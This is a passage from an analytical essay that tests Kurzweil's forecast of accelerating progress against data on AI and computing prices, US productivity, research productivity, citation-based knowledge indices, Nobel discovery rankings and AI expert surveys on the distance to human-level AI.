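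In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize AI's 13-fold annual price decline as four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These must be ratios of logarithmic rates, since dividing 13 by 54 gives a factor below one, which would mean that electricity was getting more expensive. They therefore compare halving times, which are about three months for AI, thirteen months for DNA sequencing and nearly fifteen years for electricity.

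The ranking compares about three years of AI prices with a century of electricity prices ending in 1973, and a short period of rapid change can look exceptional beside a long average. But on Epoch's figures, AI still leads when compared with computing's fastest decade, 1985 to 1995. Computing prices then fell by 74 percent a year on Nordhaus's logarithmic measure, less than a third of the AI rate.

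A bigger difficulty is that researchers disagree about how fast AI prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of yearly price falls ranging from 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some performance levels. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) examined posted prices for more than 3,000 models. The price of a given model fell by 0.10 log units a year in 2025 and 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73, halving about every eleven months. At 0.73, AI prices would be falling as fast as computing prices did in their fastest decade, but more slowly than DNA sequencing prices in Farmer and Lafond's data. Zhu's and Roodman's estimates probably differ partly because Roodman always switches to the cheapest model that reaches the score, which not every buyer does.

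Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the amount of text they used grew faster than the price per unit of text fell. All of these figures can be correct, because a fixed exam score, a unit of text and a finished task are different products.

Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data left Zhu's ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but shifted the price trend by 0.49 log units a year. Any rate of progress depends on the distances between models, which were not as secure as their order.

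The price of electricity has a more stable meaning than the price of a benchmark score, because a kilowatt-hour could run the same lamp in 1973 as in 1900. A benchmark score is based on a fixed set of questions, so changes in its price show how quickly an existing ability becomes affordable, not how quickly AI gains new ones.

### Computing before and after 2000

Computing has the longest detailed record for testing Kurzweil's forecast. Nordhaus (2002) estimated in *The Progress of Computing* that performance per constant dollar had improved by a factor of between one and five trillion since 1900. The 2007 version implies a factor closer to 100 billion by 2000. A factor of one trillion equals about 40 doublings, and a factor of 100 billion about 37.

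The newer series, by Coyle and Hampton, covers 2000 to 2022. They report declines in base-10 logarithms, so their average of 19.5 percent a year for 2000 to 2005 means that the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell by 36 percent a year. The decline slowed to 19 percent a year from 2005 to 2015 and to 3 percent a year after that.

Coyle and Hampton's series tracks the price of chips, while Nordhaus priced whole computers, but the two agree well for the years they overlap. Nordhaus's rate for the years after 1995 equals 26 percent in base-10 terms, and Coyle and Hampton found 25 to 26 percent for 2000 to 2005 on benchmarks that run many tasks at once. Chips improved much less at running a single task, so the table includes both kinds of benchmark, using the scores for whole-number arithmetic.

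| Performance per dollar | Growth, 1900–2000 | Growth, 2000–2020 | Doublings, 1900–2000 | Doublings, 2000–2020 | Later gain ÷ earlier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 1 trillion-fold | 20-fold | 40 | 4.3 | 19 |
| Average of four benchmarks | 1 trillion-fold | 88-fold | 40 | 6.5 | 87 |
| Many tasks at once | 1 trillion-fold | 420-fold | 40 | 8.7 | about 420 |

On every benchmark, performance per dollar rose far more, measured by difference, in the twenty years after 2000 than in the century before. As with world output, this is a weak test, because the level in 1900 was so low that anything more than a doubling after 2000 would pass. The result reverses if one subtracts costs instead, because nearly all of the fall in dollars per computation came before 2000.

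Kurzweil's forecast fails badly if progress is measured by ratios. Matching the twentieth century's progress would have taken 40 doublings in twenty years, or one every six months. The actual doubling time was between 2.3 and 4.7 years, so percentage growth was at best slightly faster than the century's average (a doubling every 2.5 years) and much slower than from 1945 to 2000 (about every 1.5 years).

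Coyle and Hampton set their indices for ordinary processors and GPUs to the same level in 2006, so the indices exclude any immediate gain from switching between the two types of chip. A LessWrong post, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, added a single GPU from 2023 to Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar and concluded that his trend had continued almost unchanged.

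Kurzweil's 2001 formula for computing predicts growth of about 450,000-fold between 2000 and 2020. Even if switching to GPUs had multiplied the table's 420-fold gain by another hundred, the total would be 42,000-fold, which is less than a tenth of the prediction and only about 15 doublings, far short of 40.

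## Productivity, research effort and knowledge since 1870

Computing is only one part of an economy, so economists usually judge technology as a whole by output per hour of work or by total factor productivity (TFP), which also accounts for the buildings and machines people work with. In percentage terms, both have grown more slowly in the United States since 1970 than in the fifty years before.

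### Gordon's special century

Robert Gordon, the sceptic in the productivity bet, thinks the century from 1870 to 1970 changed American life more than any other period. In 1870, working-class families carried water home in pails and heated it over a fire, and some people bathed once a month. *The end of economic growth* (Gordon, 2016) reports that no American household had electricity in 1880, while nearly every urban home had it by 1940. By then 94 percent had water and sewer pipes, and 56 percent had refrigerators. A newborn's life expectancy rose from 45 years to 72 over the century.

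Gordon's main argument is that changes like these can happen only once. *The End of U.S. Economic Growth Has Already Happened* (Gordon, 2014) gives three more examples: motor vehicles and aircraft replaced horses, people moved from farms to cities, and infant mortality fell from 20 percent to 1 percent. Gordon thinks progress since 1970 has been fast only in entertainment, communications and computing, and spending on these was about 7 percent of GDP in 2014.

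The examples are good evidence that these gains can't recur, but as a measure of progress they favour the earlier period. The share of homes with electricity can't exceed 100 percent, and infant mortality can't fall below zero. Once infant mortality has fallen from 20 percent to 1 percent, no later period can match that drop of 19 percentage points. Measured by ratio, however, a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent equals any earlier halving.

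Productivity has no such ceiling. US output per hour grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, by 2.8 percent from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.7 percent after that. Since 1970, total factor productivity has grown at barely a third of its 1920–1970 rate. But growth in output per hour was unusually fast only in the second half of Gordon's century, which ran from 1870 to 1970. In the first half, when Americans were getting the telephone and the electric light, output per hour grew about as slowly as it has since 1970.

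Gordon's explanation is that major inventions took decades to have their full effect. The economic historian Paul David counted almost four decades between the opening of Edison's first power station in Manhattan, in 1882, and the jump in productivity that came with electric factories in the 1920s. Cars also took time to spread. Americans had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 26.8 million in 1930.

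Such delays make it hard to tell from productivity data when progress occurred. In their survey *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood (2019) note that the output gains of 2018 may come from things people learned in 2004 or even 1983. Productivity growth from 2000 to 2020 therefore includes gains from some inventions of the 1990s and leaves out many of the gains from inventions of the 2010s.

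Computers eventually raised productivity. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.38 percent a year in 1972–1996 to 2.54 percent in 1996–2004, then fell to 1.33 percent. Gordon concludes that the digital revolution raised productivity growth for eight years, whereas electricity and the engine had raised it for half a century. That conclusion may be premature, because by his own account productivity rose rapidly in the late 1930s and the 1940s, more than fifty years after Edison's power station opened. In 2014 the personal computer was less than forty years old.

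### Light, aspirin and the price index

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Gordon's university, thinks productivity is the wrong measure. In City Journal, he argues that many of the most important inventions, such as aspirin, lightbulbs, water chlorination and contact lenses, barely registered in national accounts because they were so cheap. National accounts also give no value to leisure, although technology has made free time far more enjoyable.

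The history of lighting is the classic example of how much technological progress a price index can miss. William Nordhaus estimated the price of light itself, measured in lumen-hours, rather than the price of the candles, oil, gas and electricity used to produce it. In 1800, a thousand lumen-hours cost Americans about 40 cents. By 1992 they cost about an eighth of a cent, a more than 300-fold fall even before adjusting for inflation. A conventional price index for light rose three- to fivefold over the same period, so it overstated the change in price by a factor of about a thousand or more.

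The error arises when people change products. Suppose a family spends $10 a year on candles, then switches to electric light that costs the same but is ten times as bright. A statistician who follows the price of candles until the switch and the price of electricity after it will join the two series at that point, and the index will show no change, even though the price of light has fallen by 90 percent. Since statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, the family's tenfold gain in light is also missing from measured economic growth.

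So growth figures probably understate progress, perhaps greatly. This alone doesn't explain a slowdown, because statisticians also missed gains in the past. The table shows what Gordon's figures would mean under different assumptions about the missing growth.

| Output per hour, growth per year | 1920–1970 | Since 1970 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.1 points |
| Statisticians miss 1 point in both periods | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1.1 points |
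| They miss 1 point, then 2.1 points | 3.8% | 3.8% | none |
| They miss 1.5 points, then 0.5 points | 4.3% | 2.2% | 2.1 points |

Measurement error would have to have grown by 1.1 percentage points a year to account for the whole slowdown. Mokyr's examples don't show such growth, because aspirin, lightbulbs and chlorination all spread during Gordon's special century. Cowen and Southwood make the same point about penicillin, whose price never reflected the number of lives it saved. If statisticians have become better at adjusting for quality, correcting the figures would make the slowdown larger.

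Free online services are the most likely source of a growing measurement error, but the estimates that Cowen and Southwood collected are small. One estimate from 2012 put the value of free internet services at about $106 billion a year, well under one percent of American GDP. They also report that slower productivity growth since 2004 had left GDP about 15 percent below its earlier path. The whole technology sector made up 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004, so for mismeasurement to explain the gap, statisticians would have had to miss output worth about twice what they recorded for the sector. Productivity growth also slowed by similar amounts in countries with much smaller technology sectors, and the American slowdown began in 1973, long before the web.

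The omission of unpaid housework from national accounts also weakens the optimists' case. As women moved from housework into paid jobs, the accounts added their new output without subtracting what they no longer produced at home. Unpaid household services fell from about 37 percent of GDP in 1965 to 23 percent in 2017, so official figures probably overstate economic growth over those decades.

Mismeasurement is therefore a good reason to doubt any estimate of a century's total progress, and to suspect that the true total is much larger, but it is a much weaker reason to think that progress has kept up its pace since 1970.

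### Equal steps or equal percentages

A simpler objection to the slowdown concerns the arithmetic and doesn't dispute Gordon's figures. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) gives growth rates for output per hour in three periods. The table converts them into levels, with 1920 as 100, and into the average number of points added each year.

| Output per hour | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
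|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 2.82% | 1.75% | 0.97% |
| Level at the end | 402 | 750 | 826 |
| Points added per year | 6.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |

Growth slowed twice when measured in percentages, but when measured in points it sped up by about 60 percent after 1970 and slowed only after 2006. Even in that last decade, output per hour rose by more points a year than in Gordon's best half-century.

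The economist Thomas Philippon thinks absolute gains are a better guide than percentage growth, at least for TFP. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he sets American TFP to 1 in 1947 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That annual gain is 2.45 percent of the 1947 level, 1.24 percent of the 1987 level and 0.99 percent of the 2007 level, so steady absolute progress looks like a long slowdown when measured in percentages.

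Both curves fit the early data well, so Philippon tested them on later data. He fitted each to the years 1947–1983 and used it to predict 1984–2019. The straight line came close, and the exponential curve ended far too high. He then made forecasts throughout 1900–2019, updating the trend each year. The exponential model's errors were about 25 percent larger than the straight line's ten years ahead and over 40 percent larger twenty years ahead.

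In *Is Growth Additive?*, a later version of the work, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the models more formally. They began by giving the exponential model a probability of 90 percent, then adjusted the odds according to how well each model had predicted TFP ten years ahead. The data up to 1960 hardly changed the odds, but by 2022 nearly all the probability had shifted to the additive model, in which TFP grows by constant steps. The evidence for China was ambiguous, since TFP there stagnated until about 1980 and then rose steeply. The evidence favored the additive model in almost all the other countries they studied. Ireland was an exception, but GDP is a poor guide to its domestic economy.

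Even so, the additive model fits only if its yearly step is allowed to change occasionally. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, Philippon's step is 0.017 until 1933 and 0.057 afterwards, a more than threefold rise that he attributes to electrification. For earlier centuries he used British income per person as a rough substitute for TFP and found steps of 0.0014 from 1650 to 1830 and 0.0058 from then until the First World War. Progress was linear within each era but faster than exponential across them, because over the whole span the step grew about fortyfold while the level grew about seventeenfold. Hanson's sequence of growth modes is similar, except that growth within each mode was exponential.

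The straight line also depends on how economists define TFP. Some treat technology as multiplying the effect of labour alone, which amounts to raising Philippon's series to a power of about 1.4. If his version is straight, theirs curves upward, just as chip density and feature length follow different curves. Philippon also counts the gains from better-educated workers as part of TFP. When he took them out, the increments in TFP shrank slightly over time, but the change was not statistically significant.

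The deeper disagreement is about how much existing knowledge helps people discover more. The exponent φ in the growth rule *x′ = g·x^φ* measures this effect. If φ = 1, x grows by a constant percentage, and if φ = 0, it grows by a constant amount. Jones and colleagues put φ close to zero for the economy as a whole. Philippon imagines that the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. TFP would now be 58 percent higher under the exponential model, because every later discovery would have built on a higher base, but only about 10 percent higher under the additive model. He finds the exponential result hard to believe.

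Mokyr argues the other side in VoxEU, describing how better microscopes in the 1820s prepared the way for the germ theory of disease, and how X-ray crystallography, from 1912, led to the structure of DNA forty years later. Cowen had said that earlier generations picked the low-hanging fruit, and Mokyr answers that science builds taller ladders. Philippon replies to this kind of example that a microscope which leads to a new medicine is a single benefit. Growth becomes exponential only if the medicine then helps people build a better microscope, and so on. Mokyr believes that science and its instruments do form such a loop. Judging by the productivity record, the loop seems weak across most of the economy most of the time, though it may have been strong during the jumps between eras.

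### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The Center for Data Innovation's best argument against Biden was that innovation gets harder. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this idea in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. Chip density has kept doubling about every two years, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in this field therefore fell by a factor of about 18, or 6.8 percent a year. By the paper's estimate, research productivity across the whole American economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, which Cowen and Southwood translate into a halving every 13 years.

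By this definition, if each researcher had stayed as productive as in the early 1970s, an 18-fold increase in researchers would have made chip density double about every six weeks instead of every two years. But research productivity rises if it is measured by transistors added rather than percentage growth. Over forty years, doubling every two years multiplies both density and the yearly addition to it by about a million. With 18 times as many researchers, the yearly addition per researcher is still about 58,000 times as large. Philippon cites a critique by Alexey Guzey and others that makes this objection.

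The objection is much weaker outside computing. Measuring progress in steps instead of percentages multiplies the change in research productivity by the factor by which the technology's level has grown. That factor is a million for chips. For American TFP, it was about 3.4 between the mid-1930s and the mid-2010s on Philippon's figures, which turns a 41-fold fall into one of about twelvefold. Crop yields grew by about 1.5 percent a year and took nearly half a century to double, so counting bushels instead of percentages would not come close to offsetting the more than 23-fold rise in the number of researchers working on corn and soybeans. Jones and colleagues also accept that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

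Cowen and Southwood accept the direction of the finding but doubt its size. If research had become so much less productive, one might expect researchers' wages to have collapsed, but they have not. Many people counted as researchers now spend much of their time on teaching or administration. A company may also need more scientists than it once did to fit an idea to a particular product, which raises the number of researchers per idea without making discovery itself harder. And comparisons over fifty years can cover only fields that existed fifty years ago, so they leave out young fields, such as research on social networks, where discoveries may still come easily.

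Dividing by population can make progress appear to fall even when the total is rising. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist, took 7,198 advances from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate per person has declined in recent decades. Cowen and Southwood point out that the total mostly rises, and that each advance now reaches far more people. A forecast like Kurzweil's concerns the total, so a fall in progress per person, or per researcher, does not refute it.

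Falling research productivity affects how long a trend can last. If productivity halves every 13 years, the number of researchers has to double every 13 years just to keep percentage growth constant. Cowen and Southwood put the doubling time for the number of scientists worldwide at about 16 years, but the number in North America grows by only 1.6 percent a year and so takes 44 years to double. Anyone who extends an old doubling time into the future also assumes that research effort will keep growing, or that something else, such as automated research, will replace that growth.

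### Papers and the knowledge index

Researchers can also try to measure knowledge directly. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but many papers add little. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million American patents from 1976 to 2020. They found that a knowledge index based on citations rose almost linearly for both.

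The index treats each paper as a belief and each citation as a link through which one belief inherits from another. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty that one yes-or-no question removes. It starts with the uncertainty in the citation network when one ignores how papers descend from each other, then subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the family tree of papers is known. Kang and colleagues take the difference, which is the amount of order the tree provides, as the amount of knowledge.

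However, entropy is logarithmic, so doubling the number of items adds only one bit. Identifying one item among 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no questions, and identifying one among 2,000 takes about eleven. If a network doubles in size at regular intervals while keeping the same shape, an entropy measure should rise in a straight line regardless of what the papers contain.

A made-up network confirms this. Suppose each paper cites one earlier paper and is cited by two papers in the next generation. Kang and colleagues' formula then gives the following values.

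| Generations of papers | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 62 | 2,046 | 65,534 | 2,097,150 |
| Knowledge index (bits) | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 18.6 |

The number of papers grows exponentially, but the index grows linearly because each doubling of the network adds only about one bit. The example doesn't specify whether any paper is true, useful or new. The knowledge added per paper halves with every generation, so the formula also produces the diminishing returns that Kang and colleagues report as a finding.

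Papers in real citation networks cite many predecessors, and the index depends on the network's structure as well as its size. Kang and colleagues have some evidence that the index captures more than size. They divided the papers into 19 disciplines and 292 narrower subjects and found dates at which a subject's index began to rise at a different rate. These dates tended to coincide with highly disruptive papers, while the number of papers showed no noticeable change. An earlier study also found that the index correlates with the impact of classic papers and the work of Nobel laureates.

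The index may therefore be useful for finding important papers or turning points. It is much weaker evidence that knowledge as a whole grows linearly, because exponential growth of the network can by itself produce a straight line. The index also counts a courtesy citation the same as an essential one and ignores the content of papers, a limit that Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Sixty-one conjectures

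For evidence that doesn't depend on the index, Kang and colleagues collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and counted the years from each conjecture to its proof. They averaged the times for conjectures proved in the same year and found no significant trend in the resulting 32 values. They concluded that people have been acquiring knowledge at a steady pace.

The averages vary widely. In 1994, mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem after 357 years, Abhyankar's conjecture after 37 and the Dinitz conjecture after 15, for an average of 136 years, or 26 without Fermat. Kang and colleagues used rank-based tests, which limit the influence of such extremes, but with only 32 noisy values they could easily miss a real trend.

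A more basic problem is that the measure records the age of the problems solved, not how many people solve or how hard they are. Kang and colleagues' list contains ten proofs from each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, 19 from the 2000s and nine from the 2010s. Nearly twice as many proofs in a decade would, on a natural reading, mean faster progress, but it has no direct effect on the average duration. (The counts are not a reliable measure either, since the list came from Wikipedia and expert advice.)

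In 2026, AI systems proved several conjectures that had been open for decades or longer. Such proofs would badly distort Kang and colleagues' measure. Suppose mathematicians have a large stock of open conjectures with an average age of fifty years, and prove ten a year, more or less at random. If AI raises that to a hundred a year, the average age of newly proved conjectures will still be about fifty at first, so the measure will not show the tenfold speed-up. If people point the AI systems at the oldest and most famous problems, the average will rise, since a 2026 proof of a conjecture from 1860 would enter the data as 166 years, and the method would count this as a slowdown.

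The durations would fall, perhaps to months or days, only after AI had cleared most of the old problems, because most of the conjectures left to prove would then be new. The list also leaves out conjectures that are still open or that turned out to be false, so the method would not count an AI system's refutation of a famous conjecture, even though a refutation settles the question as firmly as a proof. A better measure would be the share of a list of open problems, fixed in advance, that people or machines prove or disprove each year.

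### Disruptive papers

Kang and colleagues used disruptive papers as a check, but the measure that identifies such papers is also disputed. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, and that patents had shown a similar decline since 1980. Funk is also one of Kang's co-authors, so the two lines of evidence are not fully independent.

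They used the CD index, which starts from the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary. Among later papers, let *nᵢ* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *nⱼ* the number that cite both, and *nₖ* the number that cite only the references. Then

CD = (*nᵢ* − *nⱼ*)/(*nᵢ* + *nⱼ* + *nₖ*)

The index runs from −1, for a paper that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it. If eight later papers cite a paper but not its references, four cite both, and eight cite only the references, the index is (8 − 4)/20, or 0.2.

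Critics argue that changes in citation habits and record-keeping explain much of the decline. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed to longer reference lists. In the example, if researchers start citing more old papers, so that 28 later papers instead of 8 cite only the original paper's references, the index drops to 4/40, or 0.1, even though the paper is no less original.

Vincent Holst and colleagues found that missing references inflate the index. When a database has no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so *nⱼ* and *nₖ* are both zero and the index is exactly 1, the highest possible score. Such gaps are more common in old records, which makes the past look more disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a significant decline remains after removing these papers. Kang and colleagues avoid this error because they calculate the index only for papers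 with at least one recorded reference.

A measure based on the text of patents gives some separate evidence of a decline. Cowen and Southwood describe a study that identified breakthrough patents as those whose wording differed from that of earlier patents and resembled that of later ones. Breakthroughs were most frequent in the 1850s and 1860s. Their frequency reached a local peak in the 1990s and then dropped steeply. The measure also helped to predict later productivity growth, which nobody has shown for the CD index.

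Even if the decline in disruptiveness is real, it does not mean that progress has slowed. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. If a field produces 100 such papers a year while its total output grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, their share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Progress would again be steady in absolute terms despite the steep relative decline.

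### American productivity before and after 2000

The productivity series go back far enough to test Kurzweil's forecast. The table's levels for output per hour come from Gordon's growth rates, with his 2004–2013 rate extended to 2020, and start at 1 in 1900. The TFP levels come from Philippon's yearly steps and start at 1 in 1890.

| | 1900 | 2000 | 2020 | Gain, 1900–2000 | Gain, 2000–2020 | Doublings, 1900–2000 | Doublings, 2000–2020 |
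|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| TFP | 1.17 | 5.55 | 6.69 | 4.38 | 1.14 | 2.2 | 0.27 |

The forecast fails for both output per hour and TFP, whether progress is measured by difference or by ratio. By difference, the twenty years brought 42 percent of the century's gain in output per hour and 26 percent of its gain in TFP. By ratio, the shares were about 15 and 12 percent. World output came much closer to the forecast by difference, but that series also includes population growth and the rapid catch-up of China and India.

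Philippon's steps add up to a level of about 6.6 in 2019, but he puts the actual level at around 8. Jones and colleagues estimate a larger post-war step of about 0.07, which fits his figure for the actual level better. With their step, the later gain in TFP is 27 percent of the earlier one, so the choice of step hardly affects the test.

To match the century's gain in twenty years, the yearly increase in TFP would have had to jump 3.8-fold in 2000, from 0.057 to 0.219. It rose 3.4-fold in the American break of the 1930s and about fourfold in the British break of 1830. Kurzweil's forecast therefore required a break about as large as the two biggest in Philippon's record, taking full effect at once. Philippon puts the chance of a break at between 0.5 and 1 percent a year, which implies a 10 to 18 percent chance of a break of any size within twenty years.

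The forecast could be right despite the productivity data only if mismeasurement had become much worse. Output per hour would have had to grow by about 3.2 percent a year after 2000, twice the rate in the table, to gain as much in twenty years as in the century before. Statisticians would have to be missing about 1.6 points of growth a year in the later period and none in the earlier one, even though the earlier period included electric light, antibiotics and the car.

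Kang and colleagues' knowledge index starts in 1920 because earlier citations were too sparse. If knowledge grew in a straight line, 2000–2020 added a quarter as much as 1920–2000. Extending the line back to 1900 makes it a fifth as much as the whole twentieth century. The forecast also fails if progress is measured by ratio. A quantity that rises in a straight line from zero or more in 1920 can grow by at most 25 percent between 2000 and 2020, and it always grows by a larger factor between 1920 and 2000.

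Counting papers reverses the result when progress is measured by difference. Cowen and Southwood cite an estimate that scientific output was doubling about every nine years up to 2012. If that pace lasted until 2020, yearly output rose more than fourfold in twenty years, and the increase was over three times as large as that of the entire twentieth century. Papers still fail the test by ratio, as does every other measure in this comparison, because twenty years at that pace contain only a little over two doublings.

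## How people judge amounts of change

Aspirin barely affects productivity statistics, and citation indices don't measure the content of papers. People can take both aspirin and a paper's content into account, so human judgement might provide the scale of progress that the statistics lack.

### Nobel discoveries in pairs

In 2018 Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field had contributed more to scientific understanding, for example the neutron or the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. According to Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, which quotes their Atlantic article, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, about 15 each. According to the blog Nanopolitan (2018), Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by the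 year it was made, not the year of the prize.

A decade's score was the probability that a random discovery from it would beat a random discovery from another decade. Physicists favored the 1910s through the 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution. The first decade of the century scored poorly, partly because the Nobel Committee was still working out what the prize was for and had awarded it for a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. The online magazine UnHerd mentions another strong period in the 1960s, followed by a decline. By contrast, New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder* reports that in chemistry and medicine the second half of the century beat the first, with no obvious trend within the second half.

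The comparison stops at the end of the 1980s, so it can't test Kurzweil's forecast. By 2018 the committee had rewarded only three physics discoveries made since 1990, too few to score. Collison and Nielsen thought this shortage was itself a bad sign for physics. Across the science prizes, the share of winning papers less than twenty years old fell from about 90 percent before the 1970s to about half by 2015. The committee may just be clearing a backlog of older work before the discoverers die. New Things Under the Sun doubts this explanation, because the committee can still move quickly when it wants to. In 2020 it awarded a prize for CRISPR gene editing less than a decade after the main discoveries.

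Even a complete set of comparisons would only rank discoveries. Suppose one decade produced two discoveries worth 10 each and another produced five worth 9 each. The first decade would win every comparison, but the second brought more than twice as much progress, 45 against 20. If the first decade's two discoveries were worth 1,000 each, it would be far ahead in total, yet the physicists' answers would be the same. The scores are also relative, so if every discovery of the century had been twice as important, no decade's score would change.

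Statisticians can turn such choices into numbers. In the Bradley–Terry model, if judges prefer one discovery to another 75 percent of the time, the preferred discovery gets three times the other's score, on the assumption that judges disagree less when the gap is larger. But the scores measure agreement. Everyone prefers $101 to $100, so the model would give those two amounts enormously different scores. To learn how large the gaps between discoveries were, Collison and Nielsen would have had to ask physicists to compare one gap with another, as Suppes and Winet did with household appliances.

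The results are more useful as evidence about research effort. The numbers of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980. If discoveries had kept the same range of importance, the best ones from a larger pool should have been better, but in chemistry and medicine they weren't. This fits the view that ideas are getting harder to find. It does not mean total progress fell, because a larger pool also contains more discoveries that never won a prize.

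### The distance to human level

Estimating progress as a percentage of a distance looks more promising than ranking it, because percentages can be added. From 2012 to 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked about fifteen AI experts what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10 percent for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie 20 percent for natural language processing, according to the research group AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, with later updates). Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, the search for solutions that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level twenty years earlier.

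Hanson's long timelines come from dividing the remaining distance by the past speed. A field that covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years moved at a quarter of a percent a year, so at that rate the other 95 percent would take 380 years. Counting from 2012, it would arrive in 2392. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives the same median date, expressed as 372 years from 2020.

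This calculation depends on the rate of progress staying constant. In the table below, the first column of results is for a constant rate, and the others are for a rate that doubles every ten or every five years, in the past as well as the future.

| Share covered in the past 20 years | Years left, constant rate | Years left, rate doubling every 10 years | Years left, rate doubling every 5 years |
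|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 | 21 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 11 |

If the rate of progress is constant, answering 10 percent instead of 5 percent changes the forecast by two centuries. If the rate doubles every ten years, it changes the forecast by about a decade. The experts' estimates of distance therefore matter much less than whether progress is speeding up. Four experts said it was, three said it was steady, two said it was slowing, and the rest gave no answer. Hanson had noticed no acceleration in the areas he knew best. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expects innovation to consist mostly of many small steps, which would make a sudden jump unlikely. He put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several.

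That forecast now looks badly wrong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that an AI company will be able to do without human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Their prediction is also a forecast, but parts of Hanson's extrapolation have already failed. Extrapolating Cardie's 20 percent at a constant rate would have put language processing at human level in 2093, but AI systems have long since written competent essays and passed the bar exam.

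The share of the distance a field has covered also depends on where people put the finish line. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that researchers learn from each success how much more "human-level" involves, so the finish line moves away as they approach it. If a field has covered 50 units of an expected 100, it is halfway. If it then reaches 80 but researchers now think the full distance is 200, the reported share falls to 40 percent despite the progress. Two answers given ten years apart may therefore not be on the same scale, even if the same person gives them.

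### Newcomers and veterans

The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) put Hanson's question to a larger group, asking machine learning researchers what fraction of the distance to human level their area had covered since they started working in it. The same extrapolation gave a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure.

Much of the difference comes from experience. Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the eight respondents with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, compared with 24 for researchers with less than ten years' experience. Counted from 2016, when they answered, the medians are 146 and 28 years, so the more experienced group's answers imply an average speed about a fifth of the less experienced group's.

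Real acceleration would produce a gap in this direction, because a longer career includes more of the slow years, but it would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. Suppose the newcomers had typically worked for five years and the veterans for 25. Even if all the progress the veterans had seen happened in the last five years, its average speed over their careers would be exactly a fifth of what the newcomers saw. Acceleration alone would then require AI research to have achieved practically nothing between 1991 and 2011. AI Impacts suggests that newer researchers may instead overestimate the significance of recent progress. With only eight veterans, working in different subfields, it isn't possible to separate the two explanations.

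The survey also asked researchers which half of their career had seen faster progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 67 percent chose the second half and 10 percent the first. Respondents could compare progress over two equal periods without having to define an end goal, but they reported only which half was faster, so their answers would be the same whether progress had risen by a tenth or tenfold. The median career was six years, so the typical respondent was comparing two three-year periods, both probably within the deep learning boom. Booms also attract new researchers, so a survey taken during one will include many people who have never worked in the field at any other time.

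Other answers in the survey show that its numbers can support only weak conclusions. Researchers gave a median estimate of 40 years for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others, who were first asked about particular jobs, gave 90 years for machines to be able to do every job. Doing every task should be at least as hard as doing every job, so the second figure should not have been larger.

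AI Impacts also asked how much less progress AI would have made over ten years with half as many researchers. The median answer was 30 percent less. When asked to imagine that computing costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, respondents gave a median answer of 50 percent less. AI Impacts called progress in AI capabilities "an imprecise concept" and told respondents to use it as they naturally would. But "30 percent less" has a definite meaning only on a scale with equal steps, and two researchers who agreed on every fact about the decade could give different percentages because they had different scales in mind.

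### The intuitive linear view

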